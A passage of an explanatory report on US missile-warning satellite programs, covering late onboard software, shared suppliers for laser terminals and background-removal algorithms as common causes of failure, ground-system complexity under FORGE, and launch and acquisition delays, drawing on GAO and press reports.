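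Late software can limit what engineers learn from a test, as it did with an earlier batch of satellites. GAO reports that one contractor launched prototype satellites without the software needed to process missile data on board, and that engineers uploaded it to the first satellite only after almost two years in orbit. By then, contractors had received materials for the next two batches, so it was too late to apply the lessons to the design of those batches.

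An internal Space Force report from January 2026 found a high probability of discovering "mission-critical defects" only after the satellites were in orbit, according to *US Space Force missile alert satellites at risk of critical defects*, a Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times. The report blamed hardware delays, software integration problems and an acquisition strategy that put delivery ahead of assured performance. It also credited the program with revolutionizing missile surveillance and said that contractors were addressing the causes of its poor performance.

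The program also shows why diversity is hard to maintain. As of July 2025, only two of the four prototype builders had shown that their satellites could connect to each other by laser in space, and both used terminals from the same supplier. The five Tranche 1 contracts all used different terminal suppliers, none of which had yet made a connection in orbit. Sharing a supplier makes integration easier but also gives the satellites a common cause of failure.

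The same tradeoff affects detection. A low-orbit satellite moves quickly over the ground, so its software has to remove a constantly changing background to find a faint missile. Pentagon officials told GAO that removing this background was the most uncertain part of the tracking system. Several contractors in the first two operational batches use the same provider for their infrared sensors and background-removal algorithms. GAO notes that this lets engineers apply what they learned from the prototypes to the later satellites. But if those algorithms wrongly discard a certain kind of missile as background, satellites from several companies may all miss it, and an ensemble that works only with the processed data can't recover it.

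Larger warning satellites depend on complicated ground software too. The Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE) program is replacing the ground system for the Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared satellites. Hays writes that systems like it are becoming increasingly complex as they do more to connect different networks. GAO warned earlier that the first polar satellite would probably launch late and cost more if FORGE's command functions were still immature at the end of fiscal 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

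Some delays have causes other than software. The first of the new geostationary satellites slipped to March 2026 or later because the launch schedule was crowded, according to Breaking Defense's *First Next Gen OPIR missile warning launch pushed to 2026* (2025). GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that major American weapons programs now take more than twelve years on average to deliver a capability. A new detection algorithm should take far less time than a new satellite, but it would still have to go through the same boards and work with the same ground systems.

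The Space Development Agency plans to award contracts for a new batch of satellites every two years. Engineers would have to repeat much of the integration testing for each batch anyway, so replacing the detectors at the same time would be cheaper. But the agency announces its contracts and launches, so an adversary would know roughly when each new detector was due.
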